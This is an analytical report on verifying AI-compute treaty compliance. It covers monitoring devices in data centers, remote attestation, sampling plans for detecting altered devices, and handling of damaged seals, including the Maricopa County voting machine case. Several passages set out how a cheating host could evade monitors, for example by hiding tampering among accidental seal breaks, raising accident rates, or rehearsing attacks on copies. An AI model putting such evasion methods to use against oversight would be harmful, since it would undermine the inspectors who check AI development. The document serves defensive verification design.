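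In a laboratory test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, evaluated a cap on the traffic between servers, an idea that Scher and Thiergart had also studied. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, whereas a server that only answers users' questions sends little to the others. On two servers with two AI chips each, training produced about a gigabyte of traffic a second, roughly 100,000 times the ten kilobytes or so produced by answering questions. A training method designed to save bandwidth cut the total traffic about a hundredfold, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that the cap withstood this attempt to evade it. However, loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the cap, so inspectors would need a way to recognise that harmless case. The host ran the monitoring software and vouched for the readings, so the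 test showed that the measurement is informative but did not test whether a host could falsify it.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an engineering company's test of whether ordinary hardware can hash data fast enough. On a link carrying 400 gigabits a second, a server kept up when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long but not when they were the minimum size of 64 bytes. This approach would need roughly one server, two rack units high, per link, so the servers for 5,000 links would fill about 240 standard racks. They would also be hard to authenticate, since a general-purpose server has far more places to hide a switch than a neutron counter does. Amodo planned to explore a programmable chip, which could be much smaller.

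Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one group builds verification hardware and another tries to break it. One design includes a module that starts before the server does, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. One target is to estimate the work of one common AI chip from its power use with an error of at most 10 percent. The company says such hostile testing is among the least developed parts of the field. To decide how often to visit, inspectors need to know how long a host would take to alter one of these devices without leaving a trace, and nobody can say until more of this testing is done.

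Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms need years of research, but that wider access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if states let them in. An early agreement might therefore begin with more visits and fewer devices.

### How an installed device differs from a stored detector

Under New START, nobody could lawfully open the equipment store without witnesses from both sides. Data centers cannot work that way because the host's technicians need access to the servers at any hour. Using failure rates that Meta published for one of its training runs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Even if only one in ten required opening a server, technicians would open nearly ten a day. An inspecting party that sealed whole servers would have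 to either send someone to each repair or regularly accept repairs as the explanation for broken seals.

It is better to put the monitoring device in its own enclosure outside the server, so that technicians can replace a failed AI chip without breaking the device's seal. Guarantee processors are harder to separate because they work right next to the chip they monitor. A single enclosure at least gives inspectors one surface to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also discusses spreading the security functions over several parts of the chip. That provides redundancy, but it exposes each part separately and leaves no single boundary to protect.

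An enclosure around a working chip needs vents or pipes for cooling, and a seal on the lid does not cover those openings. Constant heat can also age a seal, which is why Sandia tested its colour-changing seals at high temperatures. Inspectors who use an arms control design in a data center would need new figures for how long its seals stay readable.

A stored counter can go to the laboratory without interrupting anything, but removing an installed tap leaves a gap in the log unless a spare is already running in parallel. Each spare also needs its own authentication and custody. The IAEA has the same difficulty in nuclear plants, but with far fewer devices at each site.

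Permanent possession also gives the host time to prepare. Like Tolk and Zendel, Cankaya expects it to practise on a copy and use only the attacks that work reliably. The host still has to avoid detection every time, on every layer, while inspectors need to find only one piece of evidence. It will hold back if the expected loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Altering hundreds of devices also takes people, any of whom might talk to the inspectors, so Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as a support for the hardware.

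### What remote attestation adds

Examining a device in person is slow, so an inspecting party would like to check devices remotely. In remote attestation, a device sends a cryptographically signed report about the software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the device starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it. The inspecting party sends a random number, and the device signs the hashes together with that number, which shows that the report is new. The inspecting party then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

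With this method, the inspecting party can check every device every day, including those it will not open for years. It can detect that someone has installed an old or altered program, or that a device has stopped responding. If the keys are secure, it can also detect when someone has replaced an approved device.

Like a signature on a reading, a valid attestation report does not show that the circuits around the chip can be trusted. It also does not show that the device is connected to the right cable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that an attestation for their traffic monitor would have to support the claims that nobody has tampered with the readings and that the monitor covers every link between the servers. Signed software can help with the first claim, but someone still has to check for extra cables to support the second.

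Published research has shown that physical possession of a device can make its attestation less trustworthy. In a data center, the host always has possession, so a valid attestation is much stronger evidence that outside hackers have not tampered with the device than that the host has not.

The parties may also disagree about whose key to accept. The chip's manufacturer is probably based in one of the two countries, or in an ally of one. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. The inspecting party can use its own keys in the devices it supplies, but it then has to keep those keys out of the host's reach.

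Cankaya describes another check that does not depend on a secret inside the device being tested. The inspecting party fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it and times the answers. If the memory is full of this data, no room remains for a hidden program. Wiping the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their slower storage drives would take hours. Inspectors would also have to rule out that another machine is supplying the answers, and Cankaya knows of no test that has distinguished one server's memory from its neighbour's this way.

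### Opening a sample of 5,000 devices

Inspectors cannot open every device on every visit, so they open a random sample. Suppose a data center has 5,000 monitoring devices, the host has altered 100, and inspectors open 150. The first device is sound with probability 4,900 ÷ 5,000. If it is, the next is sound with probability 4,899 ÷ 4,999, and so on. The chance that all 150 are sound is

(4,900 ÷ 5,000) × (4,899 ÷ 4,999) × … × (4,751 ÷ 4,851) = 0.046

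The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of opening at least one altered device. If each examination has a 50 percent chance of missing an alteration, the chance of discovering at least one falls to 78 percent. A host that needs to alter only one device is much less likely to be caught. The inspectors have a 150 in 5,000, or 3 percent, chance of opening that device, and a 1.5 percent chance of discovering the alteration if examinations miss half.

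The next table also shows how many visits the inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of at least one discovery.

| Devices altered | Chance per visit, perfect examination | Visits for 95% | Chance per visit, half missed | Visits for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 99 | 1.5% | 199 |
| 10 | 26% | 10 | 14% | 20 |
| 20 | 46% | 5 | 26% | 10 |
| 50 | 78% | 2 | 53% | 4 |
| 100 | 95% | 1 | 78% | 2 |

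At four visits a year, inspectors would need almost 25 years to find a single altered device with 95 percent confidence, even if no examination failed. They could cover all 5,000 devices in 34 visits by skipping those they had already opened, but the host would then know which devices were safe to alter.

The figures hold only if altered devices stay in place and repeated examinations do not all miss the same change. The second condition is as uncertain here as it is for spare counters. Inspectors should also wait until they are ready to examine the devices before naming them, so that the host cannot swap altered units for clean ones.

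Inspectors can roughly make up for a less thorough examination by opening more devices. Opening 150 devices with an examination that misses half gives the same 78 percent chance as opening 75 with a perfect one. If the perfect examination takes three times as long per device, the quick one is the better use of the inspectors' time, provided that its misses are independent.

Cankaya shows that the sample needed to detect a given percentage of false records barely depends on how many records there are. For example, 3,000 checks without finding a fault give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data center. The same is true of devices, but the sampling plan should be based on the number of devices a cheating host needs to alter, because a small percentage of a large data center can be many devices. In a data center with 50,000 devices,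 opening 150 gives a 95 percent chance of discovery if the host has altered 2 percent, or 1,000 devices. If the host needs to alter only 100, the chance drops to 26 percent.

### Which designs tolerate a few corrupted devices

That number depends on how many chips each device monitors. Suppose a secret project needs 2,000 chips, and the host hides them by altering the devices that monitor them. In each case below, the data center has 5,000 devices and inspectors open 150.

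| Chips per device | Devices the host must alter | Chance per visit, perfect examination | Chance per visit, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 (one server) | 250 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 72 (one rack) | 28 | 57% | 35% |

Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error might require one sensor or tap per chip, which could mean millions of devices, and that one per rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors. With fewer devices, however, each corrupted one hides more work, as the table shows.

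Compromising a few devices does the least harm when they are power meters on individual chips or servers. If the host alters 100 of 5,000 meters to read low, it can hide at most 2 percent of the chips, which is within the 10 percent error that Lucid Computing hopes to achieve. Compromising a few taps on individual servers also does little harm, as long as the agreement concerns projects that need many servers. Each device should have its own signing key, because a host that extracted a shared key from one device could forge reports from all of them.

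Sampling does not protect a gateway on the data center's outside link, because the host needs to corrupt only that one device. The same applies to the closed room where trusted computers analyse the data, and to any rule that a single hidden server could break. These cases need continuous custody, with cameras or guards, and several machines from different suppliers that check each other's results. Cankaya estimates that the closed room might hold as few as three racks, so strict guarding is much more practical there than across a whole data center. If the inspecting party could not maintain continuous custody, it would have to authenticate the equipment again before relying on its later results.

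For designs that tolerate some corruption, the inspection interval depends on the length of the shortest violation that matters. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Suppose the shortest such project takes three months. With one device per server, a single visit in that period is enough, since it has a 98 percent chance of discovering alterations even if examinations miss half of them. With one device per rack, inspectors would need four visits for a 95 percent chance of discovery, or one about every three weeks. If examinations miss half the alterations, they would need eight visits, or one every 11 days. The visits should be unannounced.

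Inspections will also need to become more frequent over time, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI capability. As a result, a dangerous project will need fewer chips, and the host will have to corrupt fewer devices to hide it. If the project needed only 500 chips, the host would have to alter 63 of the devices that each monitor one server, and inspectors who examined devices perfectly would have about an 85 percent chance of discovering this in one visit. Better algorithms can therefore make an inspection interval too long even if nobody has tampered with a device or found a new way past its seals.

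## Responding to a broken seal or a gap in custody

Inspectors return to an airport storeroom and find a nick in the wire of one counter's seal. Someone may have opened the case, or a trolley may have caught the wire. They must decide whether to use the counter, and what they do first determines how much they can later learn about the cause.

### The first hours

The inspectors should touch nothing until a host representative is in the room. One inspector then photographs the seal, the container and the surroundings from the same angles as the baseline pictures, while another writes down the time and the names of everyone present. IAEA inspectors have to examine the container, the way the seal is attached and the seal itself, because the agency treats all three as parts of the sealing system.

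Los Alamos National Laboratory teaches its staff a similar procedure in *Tamper Indicating Device*, a 2018 training course on seals for nuclear material. Anyone who finds a problem with a seal stops work, sets the item apart and reports it. If the staff cannot explain the problem within two hours, a central administrator investigates. The item may not go into processing or leave the site until the problem is explained, and the accounting team can mark it with a blue quarantine seal.

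Many of the problems on the course's list are innocent, such as an unreadable number, a wire that misses the hole in the bolt, or tape stuck over an old label. In one scenario, two employees found that a cable seal was two inches too short, so they used another from the same batch but logged the first one's number. Nobody noticed the error until the annual audit. An inspector who found the same mismatch on a treaty counter would have to suspect a counterfeit seal, so it makes sense to check the paperwork first.

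Inspectors should keep a doubtful seal, because a laboratory may find tool marks on it. Los Alamos staff, by contrast, destroy each seal after removing it so that no one can reuse it. Inspectors can put the doubtful seal in a bag that both parties sign and close. The device stays where it is, out of use, with new seals from both parties on its container. If the old seal was electronic, the inspectors copy its log before the battery fails.

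The host should give its explanation in writing the same day. Under New START, when a question about the escorts' conduct remained open at the end of a visit, the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let the team leader put a statement in the inspection report and the escorts add a reply. The IAEA expects to hear by the fastest means available when someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency. Prompt reporting helps an honest host, because an accident reported the same morning is easier to believe than one inspectors discover three months later.

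### How far back the doubt reaches

The inspectors next have to identify the last moment when they knew the device was sound. Suppose they fully examined a monitor in a nuclear plant in January, found its seal intact in April and July, and find the seal damaged in October. All readings since July are doubtful. If camera footage shows the seal was intact until 3 September, the doubtful period shrinks to about a month.

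The July check is reliable only if the host could not bypass the seal. If a laboratory later finds that someone skilfully reopened it, the equipment's integrity was last confirmed at the full examination in January, and the readings from the first half of the year become doubtful too.

A stored treaty counter is a simpler case because it takes no readings in storage. If the inspectors sealed it after their last visit and find the seal damaged when they return, the earlier readings remain valid and only the next use is in question.

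The inspecting party should keep readings it has marked as doubtful, since later evidence may clear them. It should record when the doubt begins and why, and trace which of its judgements relied on those readings. The IAEA notes that an anomaly in a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed nuclear material, and it ultimately settles the matter by measuring the material again. Remeasuring requires access to the item, so it works for a drum of plutonium that is still in the building but not for an object that the host has since taken off a missile and driven away.

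### What a damaged seal proves

A damaged seal is weaker evidence of tampering than it appears. Suppose that hosts have tampered with 1 percent of devices, that seals reveal 80 percent of tampering, and that 2 percent of untouched seals look damaged anyway. Among 10,000 devices:

- Hosts have tampered with 100, and 80 of these have seals that look damaged.
- The other 9,900 are untouched, and 198 of these have seals that look damaged.

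The chance that a damaged seal means tampering is therefore

80 ÷ (80 + 198) = 0.29

A 29 percent chance is far too high for the inspectors to go on using the device and far too low for them to accuse the host. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Devices tampered with | Seal in the example | Seal with fewer false alarms (0.5%) | Weaker seal (reveals 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 14% | 1% |
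| 1% | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 95% | 53% |

Nobody knows the figures in the left-hand column. Two analysts who disagree about the host's honesty can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same nicked wire.

Laboratories can estimate the other two inputs. *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report* (Horton and Waddoups, 1993) describes how Sandia tested seals for durability in handling, which bears on false alarms, and for resistance to tampering, which bears on the detection rate. The 80 percent in the example is probably too high, since Johnston found most seals easy to defeat. The detection rate also depends on the person checking the seal. *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, from CITP, a research center at Princeton University, quotes a computer security expert who studied the tamper tape on voting machines. With great effort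 he could distinguish peeled tape from untouched tape, but he did not see poll workers take that much care.

A second seal on an inner case makes it much easier to judge whether tampering occurred. If it has the same error rates as the outer seal and the two seals' errors are independent, the chance of tampering rises to 94 percent when both look damaged and falls to 8 percent when only the outer one does. But dropping the crate can damage both seals at once, so inspectors need to consider whether a single accident could explain all the damage they see.

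### Four ways to proceed

The inspectors can re-authenticate the device, replace it, retire it, or use its data with less weight.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-authenticate | Keeps equipment that is scarce or built into a wall; may reveal what happened | Takes time; can miss a skilled alteration; the host may want to certify the device again |
| Replace from a protected pool | Lets the inspection go on; frees the suspect device for laboratory study | Uses up a spare; the spares may share the same gap in custody |
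| Retire | Removes the suspect device from all later readings | Costs a new unit; may leave nothing to measure with until it arrives |
| Use with less weight | Keeps some information when there is no alternative | Rewards a host that wants the readings to count for less |

It is usually best to replace the device and examine the old one afterwards, but the spare has to come from somewhere the suspected intruder could not reach. If the damage suggests that someone broke into the storeroom, every device in it is suspect, including those with intact seals. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using a spare they brought from home or one from another airport.

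Giving the data less weight makes sense when the damage could not have affected the measurement much, or when another instrument covers the same spot. The IAEA rules this out if someone has compromised a component critical to the instrument's security, such as one that holds secret keys, because the agency then cannot authenticate the data or base its conclusions on them.

Inspectors can conclude little from a low reading on a suspect neutron counter, but they still need to explain a high one, because a host has no obvious reason to incriminate itself. The most likely explanation may be a fault.

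### Hiding behind accidents

A host that knows some seals break by themselves can hide tampering among the accidental breaks. Suppose a site has 200 monitoring devices and 2 percent of untouched seals look damaged at each visit. Inspectors will find about four damaged seals on an average visit. If the host alters two devices, they will find five or six, which is within the normal range. If inspectors raise an alarm only when they find nine or more, they will have a false alarm on about one visit in 50, but they will detect a host that altered two devices only about 8 percent of the time.

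The host can also make accidental damage more common. If careless forklift drivers raise the share of untampered seals that look damaged from 2 to 10 percent, the chance that a damaged seal was tampered with falls from 29 to 7 percent. The host can do this without touching any device, and it can blame the damage on a busy warehouse.

The IAEA expects safeguards to deter states through the risk of early detection. If inspectors always attribute a broken seal or a gap in custody to an accident, a host runs no such risk, however good the seals are. Accusing the host every time would be no better, because 198 of the 278 accusations in the example of 10,000 devices would be false, and a host that expects an accusation has little reason to report real accidents.

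The inspecting party can keep a tally of damaged seals, compare damage rates between sites and between similar devices at the same site, and ask the host to explain any rate well above the others. It can also ask for practical changes, such as a steel guard around each seal or a different route for the trolleys. If the damage continues after these changes, an accident becomes a less believable explanation. Charging the host for each replacement would give it another reason to be careful.

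### Replacement without accusation

The parties can avoid many arguments by agreeing in advance on what happens when a seal looks damaged. Under an automatic rule, a spare replaces the device, and the inspecting party takes the original to its laboratory. Nobody has to prove tampering or admit carelessness, and the inspection continues the same day, so an honest host loses little by cooperating.

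Such a rule needs a shared standard for what counts as damage. The parties could agree on a set of sample photographs, or train their inspectors and escorts together on seals that specialists have opened and closed. In *Why seals can't secure elections*, Appel calls for a similar approach to voting machines, with open rules on seals and training in detecting tampering for witnesses from the parties and the public. Appel doubts that this is practical for elections and knows of no attempt to do it. It should be easier for two governments that each send a small number of professionals, but the host would also learn from the standard which marks the inspectors will overlook.

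The greater weakness is that the rule can let a cheating host keep trying without penalty. Suppose the host alters a device, the seal reveals it 80 percent of the time, and the only consequence is a replacement. The host can then try again with the new device. The chance that at least one altered device gets past the inspectors is 67 percent after five attempts and 89 percent after ten.

Examining every device that comes out changes these odds. If the laboratory finds nine alterations in ten, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting past the seal check, a 72 percent chance of giving the laboratory proof of tampering, and an 8 percent chance of ending with neither. A host that keeps trying succeeds before it is caught with probability

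0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.72) = 0.22

The host may object to releasing a device that has measured secret items, which would prevent the laboratory from examining it. The host may also claim that the inspecting party planted the alteration. To answer that claim, both parties can seal the old device for the journey, and the host's experts can watch the laboratory open it.

Either side could abuse an automatic replacement rule. A host could cut seals to use up a small pool of spares, or to force the use of a spare that it has already altered. Where the host supplies the equipment, inspectors could cut seals to get hold of devices that the treaty gives them no right to take to their laboratory. A limit on replacements guards against both. After a third replacement at one site in a year, for example, the treaty's joint commission could meet to discuss the causes before any more devices change hands.

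### The voting machines of Maricopa County

Election officials in Arizona retired several hundred voting machines in 2021 because they could not establish what had happened to the machines outside their custody. After the 2020 presidential election, Republicans in the state Senate had subpoenaed equipment from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and given it to contractors led by Cyber Ninjas. The county was in much the same position as an inspecting party that gets its counter back after the host's technicians have had it.

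Hobbs (2021), in *Subpoenaed Election Equipment*, a letter to the county's supervisors dated 20 May, urged them not to use the machines again. Katie Hobbs was then Arizona's secretary of state, the official who oversees the certification of voting equipment. Her letter gave three main reasons:

- The contractors had not allowed any election official or expert observer from her office to stay with the machines throughout.
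- They had not provided a continuous, clear video stream of the area where they kept and handled them.
- They had not fully disclosed what they did.

Her office had consulted security experts, including some at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and all of them advised against reuse.

Hobbs also considered having an accredited laboratory re-authenticate the machines, at considerable cost. She wrote that machines generally do not return to service even after such an examination, because the laboratory cannot guarantee that it has found every problem. She did not allege that anyone had altered a machine. According to KTAR News' *Maricopa County files $2.8M notice of claim over election equipment costs*, Ken Bennett, the Senate's liaison to the review, said that nothing had happened to the equipment in the Senate's possession that made it unusable. Examining the machines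 could not prove either side's position.

Maricopa County (2021) announced on 28 June that it would never use the subpoenaed equipment again. The county had recognized the risk in February, when it asked a court for guidance on the subpoenas, and had obtained backup equipment for the elections in March and May. The decision did not follow party lines, since Hobbs was a Democrat and Republicans controlled the county's board.

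In July the board agreed to pay the manufacturer, Dominion Voting Systems, for 385 polling-place machines, nine central counting machines and related hardware. The Washington Examiner's *Maricopa approves financial claim against Arizona Senate for cost of voting machines* reports that the county asked the Senate for $2,833,220, or about $7,200 per machine including the related hardware. The vote to make the claim was unanimous, according to AP's *Maricopa County seeks reimbursement for new voting machines* (2021). The Senate's president had signed an agreement in April to cover the county's costs from the audit, but the Copper Courier later reported that the Senate would not have to pay. A treaty that makes the host pay for replacements should therefore also specify how the inspecting party collects the money.

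Hobbs limited her warning to the machines that had left the county's custody. The Dominion design kept its certification, so the county could order more of the same machines. Similarly, if an inspecting party has already authenticated the design of a treaty counter it retires, it only has to confirm that the new unit is a true copy.

### Whether an examination can repair the gap

Re-authentication can restore much of the lost confidence in a device but rarely all of it. In the example of 10,000 devices, a damaged seal meant a 29 percent chance of tampering. Suppose inspectors then examine the device using a method that detects 90 percent of alterations, and they find none. The chance of tampering falls to about 4 percent, which is still four times the 1 percent rate for devices in general. The examination would have to detect 97.5 percent of alterations to reach that rate, and 99.5 percent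 to match a device with an intact seal, which has about a 0.2 percent chance of tampering.

Even a perfect examination of the equipment cannot show that readings taken during the gap are genuine, because the host may have swapped parts and put the originals back before the inspectors returned. The inspecting party can confirm or replace those readings only with other evidence, such as data from a second instrument or a new measurement of the same items. The IAEA faced a similar problem at Karaj.

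Replacing a unit is cheaper than examining it when the price of a new one, plus the cost of checking it against the authenticated design, is less than the cost of the examination plus the expected loss from any tampering it misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new counter and its check cost $45,000, a full examination of the old one costs $30,000, and a false reading would do $1 million of harm. If a clean examination leaves about a 4 percent chance of tampering, the expected loss is about $39,000, which brings the total to $69,000. A new unit with a 0.2 percent chance of tampering adds only $2,000, for a total of $47,000, so replacement is cheaper. If a false reading would do only $100,000 of harm, examination is cheaper, at about $34,000 against $45,000.

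By this reasoning, Maricopa County's decision was easy. If a specialist charged $1,500 a day, $7,200 would pay for less than five days' work on each machine, and the doubt would remain afterwards. An optical splitter in a data center is an even clearer case for replacement. The decision is harder for a custom neutron counter, because few exist and replacing one may take years, and for a detector built into a plant's shielded wall. In these cases the inspecting party may have to examine the device, replace the parts that could hold a hidden switch, and rely on it only where a second measurement can confirm the result.
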